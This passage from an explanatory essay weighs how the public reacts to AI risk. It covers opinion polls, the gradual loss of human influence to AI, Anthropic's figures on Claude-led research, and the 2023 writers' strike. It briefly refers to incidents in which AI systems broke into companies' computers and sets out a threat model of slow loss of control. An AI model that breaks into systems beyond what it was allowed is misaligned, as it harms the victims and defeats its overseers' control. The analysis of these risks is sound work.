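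Public opinion may have given leaders more room to act. The Pew Research Center found in 2025 that half of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37 per cent in 2021. In a Gallup survey that year, 80 per cent wanted the government to maintain rules on AI safety and data security even if these slowed development. Both surveys came before the summer's incidents, so people did not need a disaster to become worried. But neither pollster asked respondents to give up anything in particular, and people who support rules in general may disagree about which ones they want. The surveys are therefore better evidence that people noticed a danger than that they would make sacrifices to avert it.

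### Why a break-in is a poor test

A gradual loss of influence to AI might never produce a focusing event. An AI system breaking into a company's computers is such an event, because it has a date, a victim and a culprit. But nobody can name the day on which a profession lost its bargaining power or a legislature stopped understanding the advice it received.

The incentives are different too. AI companies have good reason to prevent break-ins, which can bring lawsuits, investigations and the loss of customers, but much less reason to prevent people from depending on their products. A company that makes its agents safer may even speed up the gradual loss of control, since customers will trust those agents with more work. Similarly, Christiano argues that if developers correct small failures well, people may never get the medium-sized failure that would persuade them to act on the larger danger.

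The slower change continued in 2026 while attention was on the incidents. Anthropic reported that the share of its AI research and development led by Claude, under human supervision, rose from less than 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. Anthropic's own models made these ratings, so the figures may be unreliable. The share of American firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months, according to Census figures cited by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis.

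These figures were public, so people who followed the subject could notice the trend. In his essay, Amodei raised concerns about AI systems improving themselves as well as about safety failures, so his call for a slower pace was partly a response to that trend. But people might lose more than their role in building better AI. None of the measures in the table was designed to preserve workers' bargaining power or to keep governments dependent on their citizens.

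The 2023 Hollywood writers' strike, which Jedlička mentions, is a better test of resistance to a gradual loss of control. About 11,500 film and television writers stopped work for 148 days over pay and staffing as well as AI. The contract they won lets writers use AI if the studio agrees, but studios cannot require them to use it and cannot treat its output as a writer's work. The writers secured these terms before AI had replaced many of them, acting on what they expected it to do.

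The strike shows that people can notice a slow threat and win binding protection against it without a disaster. But its success depended on an established union and on studios that still needed writers.
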